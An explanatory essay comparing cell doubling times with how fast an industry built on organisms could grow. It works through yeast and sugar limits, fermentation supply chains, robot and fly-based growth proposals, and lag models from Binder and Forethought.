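# How fast an industry supplied by living organisms could grow, compared with the doubling time of cells

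## How cell growth differs from industrial growth

A biologically supplied industrial base consists of the factories, farms, forests and equipment whose materials and products come mainly from living organisms. It includes ethanol distilleries, sawmills and vaccine factories, along with the fields and woodland that supply them. The usual measure of its size is capacity, meaning the output it can sustain per year. Cells can double in minutes or hours, but this does not by itself determine how fast the capacity that depends on them could double, because most of a distillery or a sawmill is not alive.

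The question matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence because some writers infer from the speed of cell growth that advanced AI could use biology to build a large industry very quickly. Some people think such an industry could double in days, while others think delays and slow inputs would limit its growth, however fast the cells divide.

A quantity that grows exponentially at a steady rate λ increases from N₀ to N₀e^(λt) after time t, so its doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by λ. An industry that doubled every week would have a growth rate of about 36 per year, compared with about 0.10 per year for one that doubled every seven years. The consultancy McKinsey projected in 2020 that the economic impact of biotechnology would double roughly every seven years, which matches the sector's past record, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Biotechnology and Synthetic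 Biology* (2026). That doubling time is about 180,000 times the 20 minutes in which a well-fed gut bacterium can divide, though it measures money and so is only a rough guide to how fast capacity grows.

Feedstock is the material that organisms eat or that a factory turns into products. It can be sugar, straw, wood, methane, or hydrogen with carbon dioxide. A fermenter, or bioreactor, is a vessel for growing cells under controlled conditions.

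Yeast can multiply rapidly in a fermenter without the plant's capacity growing. Suppose an operator seeds a tank with one gram of yeast and harvests five tonnes a few days later. The yeast has doubled about 22 times, a five-million-fold increase. The operator then empties and cleans the tank and starts again, and the next batch also yields five tonnes, as does the hundredth. To raise capacity, someone has to install a second tank and find sugar for it, or get more yeast from the first.

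### Doubling times of cells

*Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium from salt-marsh mud, is among the fastest-growing organisms known. In *Is faster always better?*, Brückner, Scherer and colleagues (2026) put its doubling time at 9.4 to 25.1 minutes, and that of *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, at about 20 minutes under the best conditions. The shortest times depend on rich broth, which supplies amino acids and vitamins made by other organisms. On glucose and mineral salts, the growth rates in the same review correspond to doubling times of 21 to 25 minutes for *V. natriegens* and about 55 minutes for a common production strain of *E. coli*. According to *Unraveling the impact of pH, sodium concentration, and medium osmolality*, researchers have seen *V. natriegens* double in under ten minutes mainly in rich broth and only for short periods of cultivation.

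More complex cells grow more slowly. In the comparative study *Scheffersomyces stipitis*, baker's yeast with plentiful glucose grew at 0.40 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 1.7 hours. Chinese hamster ovary cells, which drug companies use to make most therapeutic antibodies, take about 20 hours to double, according to *Comparative omics profiling reveals differences in biomass, energy production, and vesicle transport*. *Establishment of fast-growing serum-free immortalised cells from Chinese hamster lung tissues* (Yamano-Adachi, Arishima and colleagues, 2020) describes a faster animal cell line, which doubles in 8.1 hours.

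Microalgae, which live on light and carbon dioxide, grow at rates between those of yeast and animal cells. In *Picochlorum celeri as a model system for robust outdoor algal growth*, Krishnan, Likhogrud and colleagues (2021) measured a doubling time of about 2.5 hours for this marine alga in dilute, brightly lit flasks at 35 °C. They then grew it in outdoor ponds in Arizona, each with a surface of 4.2 square metres, and harvested every two or three days. Over four months the ponds averaged about 31 grams of dry algae per square metre per day, a record for the test site, but this output was steady rather than exponential. Every cell in a dilute flask gets enough light, but cells in a dense pond shade one another, so the sunlight falling on the surface limits the pond's total output, and doubling that output takes roughly twice the pond area.

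Outside the laboratory, bacteria usually lack the food and warmth that produce the headline figures. Nobody can easily watch them divide in a gut or a river, so Gibson, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild*, worked it out from mutations. They took the number of mutations that a species accumulates per year in nature and the number that it acquires per generation in the laboratory. Dividing the yearly figure by the per-generation figure gives generations per year, and from that the average time between divisions. For *E. coli* the result was 15 hours. They had both figures for five species:

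| Species | Laboratory doubling time (hours) | Estimated doubling time in the wild (hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* | 0.33 | 15 | 45 |
| *Salmonella enterica* | 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| *Vibrio cholerae* | 0.66 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The estimates are rough. The standard error on the *E. coli* figure is 7.7 hours, about half the estimate. The method also assumes that bacteria mutate at the same rate per generation in both settings. If stress makes wild bacteria mutate more, the true doubling times are longer than the table shows. Natural selection makes the estimates too long, by about 37 percent according to Gibson and colleagues, because it removes some harmful mutations before anyone can count them. An independent method, based on the ribosome content of cells from a cystic fibrosis patient,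 gave 1.9 to 2.4 hours for *P. aeruginosa*.

Gibson and colleagues inferred a median doubling time of about 7 hours for bacteria in the wild, compared with 3 hours for a collection of more than 200 species in the laboratory. That gap is much narrower than the one for *E. coli*, partly because many bacteria grow slowly in both settings. *High-resolution metagenomic reconstruction of the freshwater spring bloom* reports that one group of lake bacteria took 72 hours to double, or 37 hours after correcting for deaths. Some other freshwater bacteria take around two days even in culture.

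Even these longer times overstate how fast wild populations grow, because they don't account for cells that die. If a bacterium and all its descendants survived and divided every 15 hours, they would outweigh the Earth within three months. Death and starvation must therefore cancel nearly every doubling in nature.

### One kilogram of yeast and the world's sugar

A calculation shows how soon the same thing would happen to an industry. One kilogram of yeast (dry weight) that doubles every 2 hours grows to 2ⁿ kilograms after n doublings. If each kilogram of sugar yields half a kilogram of new yeast, this growth consumes 2 × (2ⁿ − 1) kilograms of sugar.

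After 18 doublings, which take a day and a half, there are 262 tonnes of yeast. They have used 524 tonnes of sugar, an amount that a single large sugar factory can make in a few hours. After 36 doublings they have used 137 million tonnes, and one more doubling would bring the total to 275 million. World production is about 181 million tonnes a year according to OECD's *Sugar*, so the yeast would use up a year's output partway through the 37th doubling, about 73 hours after the start.

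The sugar figure is reliable enough for this purpose. The Food and Agriculture Organization forecasts global sugar production of 179.2 million tonnes for the 2026/27 season (Free Press Journal, *Sugar Market Faces Bitter Outlook, FAO Projects Global Output To Fall*), and the US Department of Agriculture expects 178.1 million (Exame, *Açúcar caminha para menor estoque em 15 anos*, 2026). Using the lower number brings the end forward by less than three minutes.

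Yeast cannot easily grow that fast and also turn sugar into cells that efficiently. A fully respiring yeast can have a very high yield. In the comparative study, *Scheffersomyces stipitis*, a relative of baker's yeast, made 0.55 grams of cells per gram of glucose. Baker's yeast respires fully only when it grows slowly. Above a growth rate of about 0.20 per hour it starts turning part of its sugar into alcohol, as *Characterization of the metabolic shift between oxidative and fermentative growth* documents, and at 0.40 per hour it does this with more than half of the glucose. A 2-hour doubling time corresponds to a growth rate of 0.35 per hour, well within the range where baker's yeast loses sugar to alcohol.

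Half a kilogram of yeast per kilogram of sugar is optimistic for yeast growing this fast. In *Exploring small-scale chemostats to scale up microbial processes*, an engineered strain of baker's yeast with excess glucose made only about 0.14 grams of cells per gram of glucose. At that yield, the world's sugar would last 69 hours instead of 73. If an operator held the yeast to a growth rate of 0.20 per hour to keep the high yield, the doubling time would rise to about 3.5 hours and the sugar would last a little over five days. None of these corrections changes the outcome much, and neither would a larger harvest, since a hundred times as much sugar would last the fast-growing yeast only another 13 hours.

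After that, the yeast can grow only as fast as new sugar arrives. At the generous yield, a supply of 181 million tonnes of sugar a year supports about 90 million tonnes of new yeast every year. The cells can still divide every two hours, but yeast production can double only as fast as sugar production does. The OECD projects that world sugar output will reach 203 million tonnes by 2035, a rise of 12 percent. That projection reflects expected demand as well as supply, so it is not an estimate of how fast farms and mills could expand if expansion were a priority.

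### The supply chain behind a tonne of product

Sugar is only one of the things a fermentation plant takes from outside. In early 2024 the synthetic biology company Antheia reported that it had validated a process for brewing thebaine, a starting material for the overdose treatment Narcan, with engineered yeast. The broth from each 116,000-litre batch contains about one tonne of thebaine, roughly enough for 100 million doses, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review.

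The yeast itself can grow quickly. If the finished broth holds, for illustration, 50 grams of dry yeast per litre, the tank contains 5.8 tonnes of yeast. At one doubling every two hours, that much could grow from a single gram in about 45 hours. It would need some 12 tonnes of sugar at the generous yield, not counting any sugar that ends up as thebaine.

Those 12 tonnes come from sugarcane, which makes up over 85 percent of the world's sugar crops, or from beet, which makes up the rest. Both need land, fertiliser and a growing season, and then a mill has to extract the juice, boil it down and crystallise the sugar. The OECD describes sugar production as capital-intensive. It cites Egypt's Canal Sugar Factory, the largest beet sugar facility in the world, which can make 900,000 tonnes a year. Matching current world output would take about 200 factories of that size, along with the farms to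 supply them.

Other processes start from gas instead of crops. They need either a methane well and a pipeline, or a source of carbon dioxide and an electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen. Nothing in these supply chains grows until the gas reaches the cells.

The next requirement is the vessel, usually a steel tank with a stirrer, sterile pipework, sensors, and equipment to blow in air and carry away heat. The plant also needs smaller tanks to grow the starter culture, as well as utilities: electricity, clean water, steam for sterilising, compressed air, cooling, and somewhere to send the waste. According to the Stanford chapter, fermentation can go almost anywhere with access to sugar and electricity. This is true, but supplying them takes a good deal of other industry.

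The product then has to be separated from the rest of the tank's contents. One tonne in 116,000 litres is less than nine grams per litre, so nearly everything in the tank is water, yeast and leftover material. Separation requires equipment such as centrifuges, filters and dryers, and can take as much work as the fermentation. All this equipment needs a building, foundations and control systems. Before the plant can sell anything, it also needs a period of commissioning, when engineers test the finished equipment and bring it up to its intended output.

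In the sugar-fed version of this chain, only the crop and the yeast grow by themselves. The crop's growth is limited because people or machines have to clear new land, plant the cane and carry it to the mill. They also have to build the rest of the chain. Organisms could supply some of the materials, such as timber for a building or plastics for a pipe. The steel, pumps, sensors and electronics are the plant's non-grown share, which has to come from mines, foundries and factories, and growing more yeast does not speed up their supply. A year's sugar could support 90 million tonnes of yeast, which would fill about 16 million tanks the size of Antheia's if grown all at once at the same density.

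## The case for doubling in days

The fermentation plant in the last section needs steel, pumps and electronics that yeast cannot supply. People who expect much faster growth usually imagine an industry in which organisms replace most of the machinery. They argue that flies turn food into more flies without a factory, so if AI could design organisms that reproduced like flies and also did useful work, industry could grow almost as fast as the organisms.

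People who make this case claim different things. Some say only that physics allows machines to copy themselves in a day or less. Others use animals to estimate how fast robots could eventually multiply, after years of slower growth. The boldest forecast is that a workforce the size of humanity could exist within a year or two of AI taking over scientific research. Algae dividing in a flask are good evidence for the claim about physics, but they are little help in predicting when anyone could build such a workforce.

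### Algae as self-copying factories

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page in the book's online supplement, considers what such an AI might invent, including a microscopic factory that runs on sunlight and copies itself. Algae already do both, and their numbers can double in less than a day.

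Algae also contain ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in every living cell. A ribosome reads a strand of messenger RNA and links amino acids in the order the strand specifies, so the same ribosome can make different proteins from different strands. Ribosomes are essentially the same in bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines, so one kind of assembler makes the proteins for all of them. The supplement compares it to a universal 3D printer, though it prints only the building blocks of life. Proteins can then make other materials. Some help turn calcium and phosphorus into bone, and others produce lignin, which stiffens wood.

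This is an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because an example exists. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the example as a lower bound, because they think evolution is a poor designer. By their figures, a mutation that improves reproductive success by 3 percent takes 768 generations on average to spread through a population of 100,000, and has only a 6 percent chance of spreading at all. Changes that help only in combination are also hard to evolve. If five genes are each present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 has all five. Evolved proteins hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron, and an engineer could choose something stronger.

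These arguments are better evidence that stronger organisms are possible than that faster-growing ones are. Natural selection directly favors fast growth, and microbes go through generations quickly. Even at the 15 hours *E. coli* takes to divide in the wild, 768 generations take only 16 months. Bacteria and algae have had billions of years to evolve faster ways of copying themselves.

An alga also makes only more algae. To get pumps or computer chips from it, someone would have to redesign it or use it to build something that could make them. The If Anyone Builds It supplement treats the time this would take as a separate question. It cites the book's argument that superintelligent machines could think at least 10,000 times faster than humans, and suggests that the need for physical experiments would not slow them down much. The supplement's comparison with flight gives some reason for caution,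 since inventors could watch birds for centuries before anyone built an aeroplane. The next section, on the case for slower growth, covers Damon Binder's reply to the algae argument.

### Fruit flies, rats and the eventual speed of robots

In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask how fast robots could multiply once they can build more robots without human help. The note's doubling times are for the number of robots and other machines that do physical work. Davidson and Hadshar call the note rough, and they distinguish the initial speed from the speed robots might eventually reach.

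They put the initial doubling time at about a year, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it. One of their estimates uses figures for American manufacturing, whose buildings and equipment are worth about twice the value the sector adds in a year. Putting all of that value into new buildings and equipment would double the stock in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this by a factor of two to four, although complex factories often take more than a year to build.

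The other estimate is a payback time, the time a robot needs to earn the cost of another one. A humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for a second one in five months. Rapid growth would also require new factories, which currently take one to two years to build. Allowing for them raises the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then lower it to about a year because AI would do the planning and engineering that people now charge for, although one line of the appendix gives "a few years" instead.

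Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the eventual speed. They set aside bacteria, some of which double in hours, because such simple organisms may be unable to build complex machines. Fruit flies at least have brains and can react to what they sense. At 29 °C, a fly takes seven days to develop from egg to adult, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. At these rates, a single pair could become 202 adults in eight days, a doubling time of roughly one day.

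The estimate still holds if the growth continues. With unlimited food, equal numbers of males and females and no deaths before adulthood, a fly population would settle at a growth rate of about 0.63 per day, doubling every 1.1 days. The doubling time depends much more on how long an egg takes to become an adult than on how many eggs are laid. If females laid half as many eggs and half the young died, it would rise only to about 1.5 days.

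Flies are weak and have simple brains, so Davidson and Hadshar offer rats as a more conservative example. A rat population can double in about six weeks in good conditions, a growth rate of about 6 per year. That is still about six times the growth rate of an industry that doubles every eight or nine months. But rats don't build anything more complicated than a nest or a burrow, so they are evidence about reproduction but not about manufacturing.

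Forethought also acknowledges that flies may be unable to follow an AI's instructions. A computer chip can run any program written in its machine code, but a fly's brain has no equivalent. *Rayshubskiy lab “fly microbots” paper published in PNAS* (2025), an announcement from the Rowland Institute at Harvard, reports that Sasha Rayshubskiy's team partly got round this problem by using genetic changes, visual cues and smells to steer fruit flies. The flies walked set routes, traced words on the floor and hauled objects nearly as heavy as themselves. This control is impressive, but assembling a pump takes much more than walking and pulling.

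Davidson and Hadshar conclude that days or weeks are a reasonable "upper bound" on how fast robots could double, meaning that they don't expect robots to multiply faster than flies. One reader objected that they had the bound the wrong way round, because evolution may not have found the fastest possible design and a superintelligence could probably improve on it. The reader is logically right, since the existence of flies shows that their speed is achievable but doesn't rule out higher speeds. But a fly only has to make another fly. A system that can also make everything else in a modern economy has much more to copy, so it could easily be slower.

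### From a year to a week

Shortening the doubling time from a year to days depends on robots becoming cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times for each doubling of their growth rate. The table shows what this would mean if the first doublings took a year each. For simplicity, the growth rate doubles in steps, so the doubling time falls from twelve months to six, then to three, and to less than a week after six steps.

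| Doublings in robot numbers per step | Time until robots double in under a week | Increase in robot numbers by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 64-fold |
| 3 | 5.9 years | 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 9.8 years | 1.1 billion-fold |

If costs fell smoothly instead of in steps, these times would be a little over a quarter shorter. Either way, doubling in days comes only after years of slower growth and, in two of the three cases, an enormous expansion.

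The Earth might not be able to support much more than that. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a limit of about 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as much power as a human body (100 watts) and together they used 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the planet. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by the time of the note. The limit is about a billion times that number, and in the slowest case robots would reach it around when their doubling time fell below a week.

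Extending the cost trends to that limit gives final doubling times that range from a few days to less than a second. The sub-second figure is not credible, and it shows that a cost trend is a poor guide after a billion-fold extrapolation. Forethought acknowledges that the calculation also leaves out mines, factories and other equipment. If even one essential kind of equipment got cheaper more slowly than robots did, it could limit how fast everything else grows.

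### Duckweed and the cost of a solar collector

A solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make the panels for the next factory. The time this takes is the panels' energy payback time. One reader of Forethought's note argued that such a factory could never double in less than this time, and that the note's eventual speeds were therefore too high.

Another reader replied that duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double in a day or two. Duckweed is a solar collector that makes more of itself, so physics doesn't require a payback time of a year. The reader accepted that the limit applies to current panels but thought better technology could remove it. How soon would depend on how quickly AI improved the technology.

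A rough calculation shows how duckweed can double so quickly. If the plants on a square metre of water contain 20 grams of dry matter, they store about 0.34 megajoules of energy. An average day's sunlight might deliver 17 megajoules to the same area, so the plants could double in a day by storing just 2 percent of it. A typical solar panel converts about ten times that share of the light, but it weighs more than 10 kilograms per square metre, at least 500 times as much as the dry duckweed. Much of that weight is glass and metal, which take a lot of heat to produce.

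So a collector that weighs very little can quickly collect as much energy as it took to make. This is easier for duckweed because it produces only leaves and roots, not wiring or electricity. A similar panel would have to be extremely thin and still power a factory, and we can't learn from the plant how to build one.

### A workforce assembled from flies

The most detailed version of the case is called macroscopic biotech. Its proponent described it in online discussions about how quickly AI could transform industry. The idea is to combine the fast reproduction of small animals with the strength of large ones.

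The proposed process begins with AI-designed DNA. Scarce laboratory equipment would turn this DNA into a few fly-like organisms, which would then reproduce on cheap feed. Once there were enough, they would merge into large living robots, or biorobots. The proponent compares the merging to metamorphosis, in which an insect breaks down much of its body and rebuilds it in another form. The designed DNA would tell each cell which part of the robot to become.

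In the proponent's example, a population of 1,000 flies weighing 1 milligram each doubles every two days. The target is 10 billion robots of 100 kilograms each, or a billion tonnes in total, which is about the mass of all the humans and cattle alive today. Going from one gram to a billion tonnes is a 10¹⁵-fold increase. Fifty doublings multiply the mass by 1.13 × 10¹⁵, so the flies would get there in just under 100 days, as the proponent says. If they doubled every three days, they would need about 150 days. Starting with a million flies instead of a thousand would save only 20 days at the two-day rate.

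Almost all the growth comes at the end. After 60 days the flies would weigh about 1,000 tonnes, and in the last two days they would gain about 500 million tonnes, all of it from feed. A later section covers how quickly feedstock supplies can grow.

The design would not need most of the equipment in a fermentation plant, because an insect's body does much of what a tank's machinery does for yeast. Air reaches its tissues through a network of fine tubes, its outer skin and immune system keep out many infections, and it can walk to its food. A larger population therefore doesn't need more steel tanks. The flies themselves are the product, so nothing has to be separated from a broth. They would still need shelter and warmth, and a billion tonnes of them would need a very large system for delivering food and clearing away waste.

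AI systems running on ordinary computers would control only the finished robots, so the flies wouldn't have to understand instructions. The robots would then build mines, power stations and factories. The proponent doubts that organisms could make efficient computer chips directly, so the robots would build more conventional chip factories.

This last stage brings back many of the constraints that the flies were supposed to avoid. By the proponent's own account, the robots could keep doubling every two days only if they had enough raw materials and could turn them into power plants and factories quickly enough. Two days is therefore the doubling time of the workers, and the industry they build could take much longer to double, even with 10 billion workers speeding up construction.

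No known animal performs the merging step. Metamorphosis reshapes a single insect, whereas a 100-kilogram robot would need 100 million flies. The closest natural example may be the social amoeba *Dictyostelium*. When food runs short, up to about 100,000 of its cells gather into a crawling slug a few millimetres long. But these single cells lack the skins, guts and nerves that flies would have to take apart and rearrange. Critics also worried about waste heat from the merging, and noted that larger and more sophisticated animals generally take longer to reproduce. The plan depends on avoiding that delay by growing small bodies first and combining them later, which nobody has shown can be done with animals.

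### How long the design would take to debug

The proponent expects the first biorobots one to two years after AI automates research. This assumes that AI would then do research about 100 times faster than people, completing 100 to 200 years' worth of human work in that time. It doesn't assume that AI has already become superintelligent by improving its own software. The proponent thinks that if that happened first, AI might have little use for this kind of industry.

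One critic in the discussion argued that the relevant cycle was the time from starting to assemble a biorobot until it was doing useful work, rather than the fly's doubling time. Some faults in a living machine would appear only after weeks or months of running, whereas a programmer can often find a fault in software, fix it and have the new version running within hours. The critic also thought that once one robot worked properly, making a billion more would be comparatively easy.

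If the designers needed ten rounds of testing and each took three months, the work would last two and a half years, longer than the proponent's forecast. Testing thousands of designs at once might reduce the number of rounds, but each would still take three months. This would delay the start of growth but not necessarily slow it afterwards. But if new faults appeared whenever the robots took on a different job, the delays would continue after growth had begun.

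Pests and diseases could cause faults as well, because they evolve. The proponent replied that cattle cope well enough with parasites and that the robots could be designed to stay close to existing animals. This is reasonable for ordinary diseases but less reassuring for an animal that assembles itself from 100 million smaller ones, because nobody knows what could go wrong during assembly.

The proponent argued that simulation could shorten testing. AI would put most of its research effort into software that could model a whole organism accurately and run faster than real life. Designers could then watch a simulated robot age by several months in much less time, and find its faults before anyone grew it. They would still run physical experiments, mainly to correct errors in the software. The proponent thought a few months of experiments and computing might be enough.

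The critic doubted that the software could be this reliable for organisms unlike those used to develop it. He or she compared it to a machine-learning model trained only on British weather, which would probably forecast American weather badly, even after two centuries of studying British weather. The proponent replied that the simulations would draw on the basic laws of chemistry and physics, which are the same for every organism, as well as on biological data. That is a fair answer in principle, but a simulator also has to predict a whole animal's behaviour over several months, starting from its molecules, and small errors could build up. Another participant argued that anyone able to write such a simulator would already need a superintelligent understanding of biology, which would undercut the claim that AI of roughly human ability could do it.

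To be convincing, the forecast would need a simulator that could predict how a newly designed animal would fail weeks or months into its life, before anyone had grown one, even if the animal was quite different from those used to calibrate the simulator. Someone would also have to merge at least a few small animals into a single working body. The programme would also have to beat conventional robots, which would be doubling every week or so after about six years, according to the middle row of the table above.

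The critic would have to show that serious faults keep appearing late even when designers have good models. Records of past projects to engineer organisms could help test this if they include when each fault first appeared and whether a simulation could have caught it. If most faults appeared within days, or came from chemistry that a simulator could model, the objection would be much weaker.

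## The case that delays and slow inputs set the pace

People who doubt that a biologically supplied industry could double in days accept that flies and algae reproduce quickly, but argue that turning output into new capacity takes too long. A distillery owner with the money, steel and sugar ready can still wait a year or more for a second distillery to open, and everything that went into it produces nothing until then.

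The doubters disagree about how much this slows growth. Damon Binder, a physicist at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with today's methods, and in a few months with better ones. Some economists expect AI to have little visible effect on growth for decades.

### Payback time and lag

A factory's payback time, like a robot's, is how long it must run to earn enough to build another one. If a fermentation plant costs $100 million to build and earns $50 million a year after paying for sugar, power and repairs, its payback time is two years.

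The lag is the time between committing an input and when the capacity built with it starts to produce. It includes delivery, construction and commissioning. A plant that takes two years to open but earns back its cost within weeks of opening has a long lag and a short payback time.

Let K(t) be the capacity at time t, and let a be one divided by the payback time. If the owners reinvest everything they produce, they commit enough each year to build aK(t) of new capacity. With no lag, capacity would simply grow at the rate a. With a lag of τ years, the capacity that opens today comes from what the owners committed τ years ago, when they had less of it:

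dK/dt = a·K(t − τ)

Steady exponential growth means K(t) = K₀e^(λt). Substituting this into both sides and dividing by K₀e^(λt) leaves

λ = a·e^(−λτ)

The factor e^(−λτ) is the industry's size when the owners committed the inputs, divided by its size when the new capacity opens. Because λ is on both sides of the equation, finding its value takes a computer or trial and error.

If the lag is short compared with the doubling time, the factor is close to 1 and λ is close to a, so growth depends almost entirely on the payback time. If the lag is long, the equation is easier to interpret in logarithmic form, λ = ln(a/λ)/τ. Here a appears only inside the logarithm, while τ divides the whole expression, so even a huge improvement in a raises λ only modestly.

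In this equation, a 1 percent increase in *a* raises the growth rate by about 1/(1 + λτ) percent, and a 1 percent cut in the lag raises it by about λτ/(1 + λτ) percent. Cutting the lag therefore helps more than raising *a* when λτ is above 1, or when the lag is longer than about 1.4 doubling times at that growth rate.

Animals follow the same rule. For fruit flies, with 50 daughters a day and a seven-day lag from egg to adult, the equation gives a growth rate of 0.63 per day, which matches the figure in the last section.

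### What an 18-month lag does to fast cells

The table shows the doubling time for four payback times, first with no lag and then with lags of 9 and 18 months.

| a (per year) | Payback time | Doubling time, no lag | Doubling time, 9-month lag | Doubling time, 18-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 8.3 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 25 days | 4.0 months | 6.2 months |
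| 100 | 3.7 days | 2.5 days | 2.0 months | 3.4 months |
| 1,000 | 9 hours | 6 hours | 1.2 months | 2.2 months |

Suppose a plant takes 18 months to build and then pays for itself in five weeks, which would be extraordinary. An industry of such plants would double in about six months. If much faster cells made every plant 100 times as productive, the doubling time would fall only to about two months. Halving the construction time with the original cells would bring it to four months. Faster cells alone would have to make the plants nearly five times as productive to achieve the same result.

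An industry can double faster than once every 18 months despite an 18-month lag, because its owners can start many new plants before the first one opens. At a = 10, the industry grows 7.5-fold in the time it takes to build one plant, so it has six or seven plants under construction for every one running. At a = 1,000, it would have more than 260. Few industries could organise building on that scale, so the bottom row of the table is probably too optimistic.

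Doubling every week is out of reach with an 18-month lag, because it would require a payback time of a few billionths of a billionth of a second. Even with a payback time of nine hours, weekly doubling would require a lag of no more than about five weeks. The fly proposal in the last section removes the lag, instead of shortening the payback time, by growing workers that need no factory.

The equation assumes that owners commit everything on the first day of construction. In practice, they buy the concrete first and the control panels near the end. Binder estimates that the average input waits about half the construction time, so the 9-month column is a better guide for a plant that takes 18 months to build.

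### An economy that builds its own workers

A real industry has thousands of inputs, each with its own delay. Binder's 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* handles this with an input-output model, a table of what every sector buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), a summary of the series for general readers, he used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was right to within a couple of percentage points.

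Binder started from the US government's tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries. He added figures for each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. In the model, he then replaced every worker with robots and computers. Factories make these too, so the modeled economy can produce its own workforce.

The calculation looks for the fastest growth that satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + λBx

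where x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up as they work, such as ore and electricity. Dx replaces equipment that wears out, and λBx is the extra equipment they need to grow at the rate λ. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest possible λ. With a single industry, the sum is easy. If it uses up 40 percent of its own output, spends 10 percent on replacing worn equipment and holds equipment worth one year's output, the remaining 50 percent lets it grow at 0.5 per year, and it doubles in 17 months.

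The first part of the series assumes full automation, no other new technology, and no consumption beyond what production requires. The economy then doubles in about 15 months if factories keep their present hours, or 11 months if they run almost around the clock. Adding lags of six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment lengthens the 11-month doubling time to 13 months.

The cost of the robots has little effect on how fast the economy doubles. Binder assumes each robot costs $30,000, which it would earn back in about six weeks if it replaced labour worth $30 an hour and never stopped. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he expects, the economy doubles in just over two years at present hours. Most of the doubling time goes into reproducing factories, machines and power stations. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months.

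Forethought's research note, discussed in the last section, also gives an initial doubling time of about a year, but from much cruder figures. Binder's estimate is more convincing because it counts the whole supply chain, including the mines and machine tools that the note left out.

### Several years before the first doubling

The American economy produces too many haircuts and houses, and too few machine tools, to grow at its maximum rate straight away. In the second part of the series, Binder grouped the economy into 71 sectors and calculated the fastest route to that rate, and how long it would take, if people kept consuming as much as they do now.

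He measured progress by the output of utilities, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand. With factories running around the clock and no construction lags, utility output doubled after 2.4 years and quadrupled after 3.8. At present working hours, the first doubling took 4.3 years. Output of machinery and metals doubled within months, because the country makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires.

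With a half-year construction lag and half of output reinvested, the first doubling took 4.3 years even with factories running around the clock. The second took another 2.3 years. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts saved a few months at most, because people still needed most of them and much of the rest was housing, which is of little use for making steel.

A biological industry would probably start slowly too. People already need the food that farms grow, and few factories make large fermenters. Farms and factories would have to expand first, however short the doubling time might be later.

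### Faster methods, and the time crops and trees take

Companies chose today's methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. The third part of the series examines what they would choose if robots made labour cheap and fast growth meant that waiting gave up more output. They could do without offices and staff canteens, run every plant as well as the best ones, and use more robot labour in place of specialised machines. They could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. An economy that doubles every year would grow about a billion-fold over the life of a 30-year machine, so for nearly all of that time the machine's output would be tiny compared with the economy's.

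Binder also let the model use methods from earlier American economies, going back to 1947. A steel mill of that period employed more people but used less equipment per tonne, a trade-off that would be worthwhile if robots did the work.

| Version of the model | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, factories running almost around the clock, simple lags | 0.63 | 13 months |
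| The same without offices and other facilities for people, with AI-shortened lags | 0.88 | 9 months |
| All four changes in method, central estimate | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| Old and new methods combined, most optimistic estimate | 1.84 | 4.5 months |

Binder's own estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. The gain from removing offices is the most certain. The gain from cheaper equipment is partly guesswork, because Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, estimated how far designers could slim down each kind of equipment, and Binder acknowledges that no measurements support those numbers.

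For this part he gave each industry its own lags. He counted the time it takes to make something but not the time customers spend waiting in a queue. Buyers can wait years for a power transformer, for example, but building one takes about three months. He also assumed that advanced AI would eliminate the time spent on permits and paperwork, and that robots would build at the fastest speed anyone has demonstrated. Concrete would still need time to set, and living things would still need time to grow.

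| Industry | Production time today | Production time with advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | 3 days | 1 day |
| Most manufacturing | 1–3 weeks | 2–7 days |
| Advanced computer chips | 90 days | 30 days |
| Agriculture | 60 days | 48 days |
| Forestry | 90 days | 72 days |
| Biological drugs (cell culture) | 30–60 days | 30–60 days |

AI cuts most of these times to a third, but it shortens farming and forestry times by only 20 percent and doesn't shorten cell culture times at all. Binder therefore treats biology as one of the parts of the economy that AI can speed up least, even though cells divide much faster than anyone can build a blast furnace.

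Even so, the lags for farming and forestry are on the short side. Sugarcane usually needs about a year to grow, though an average lag of 60 days is plausible because farmers spread their spending over the season. The 90 days for forestry cover only felling and milling trees that are already standing. Once the accessible forest runs out, the lag also includes the time it takes to grow a tree.

In the model, an input that someone has to commit τ years early costs e^(λτ) times as much as one they can use at once, because of the growth they give up. At a growth rate λ of 1.5 per year, the 72-day forestry lag makes timber 34 percent more expensive, and a one-year lag makes it 4.5 times as expensive. For a pine that takes 25 years to grow, the multiple is about 20 million billion, so nobody in such an economy would plant one for its timber.

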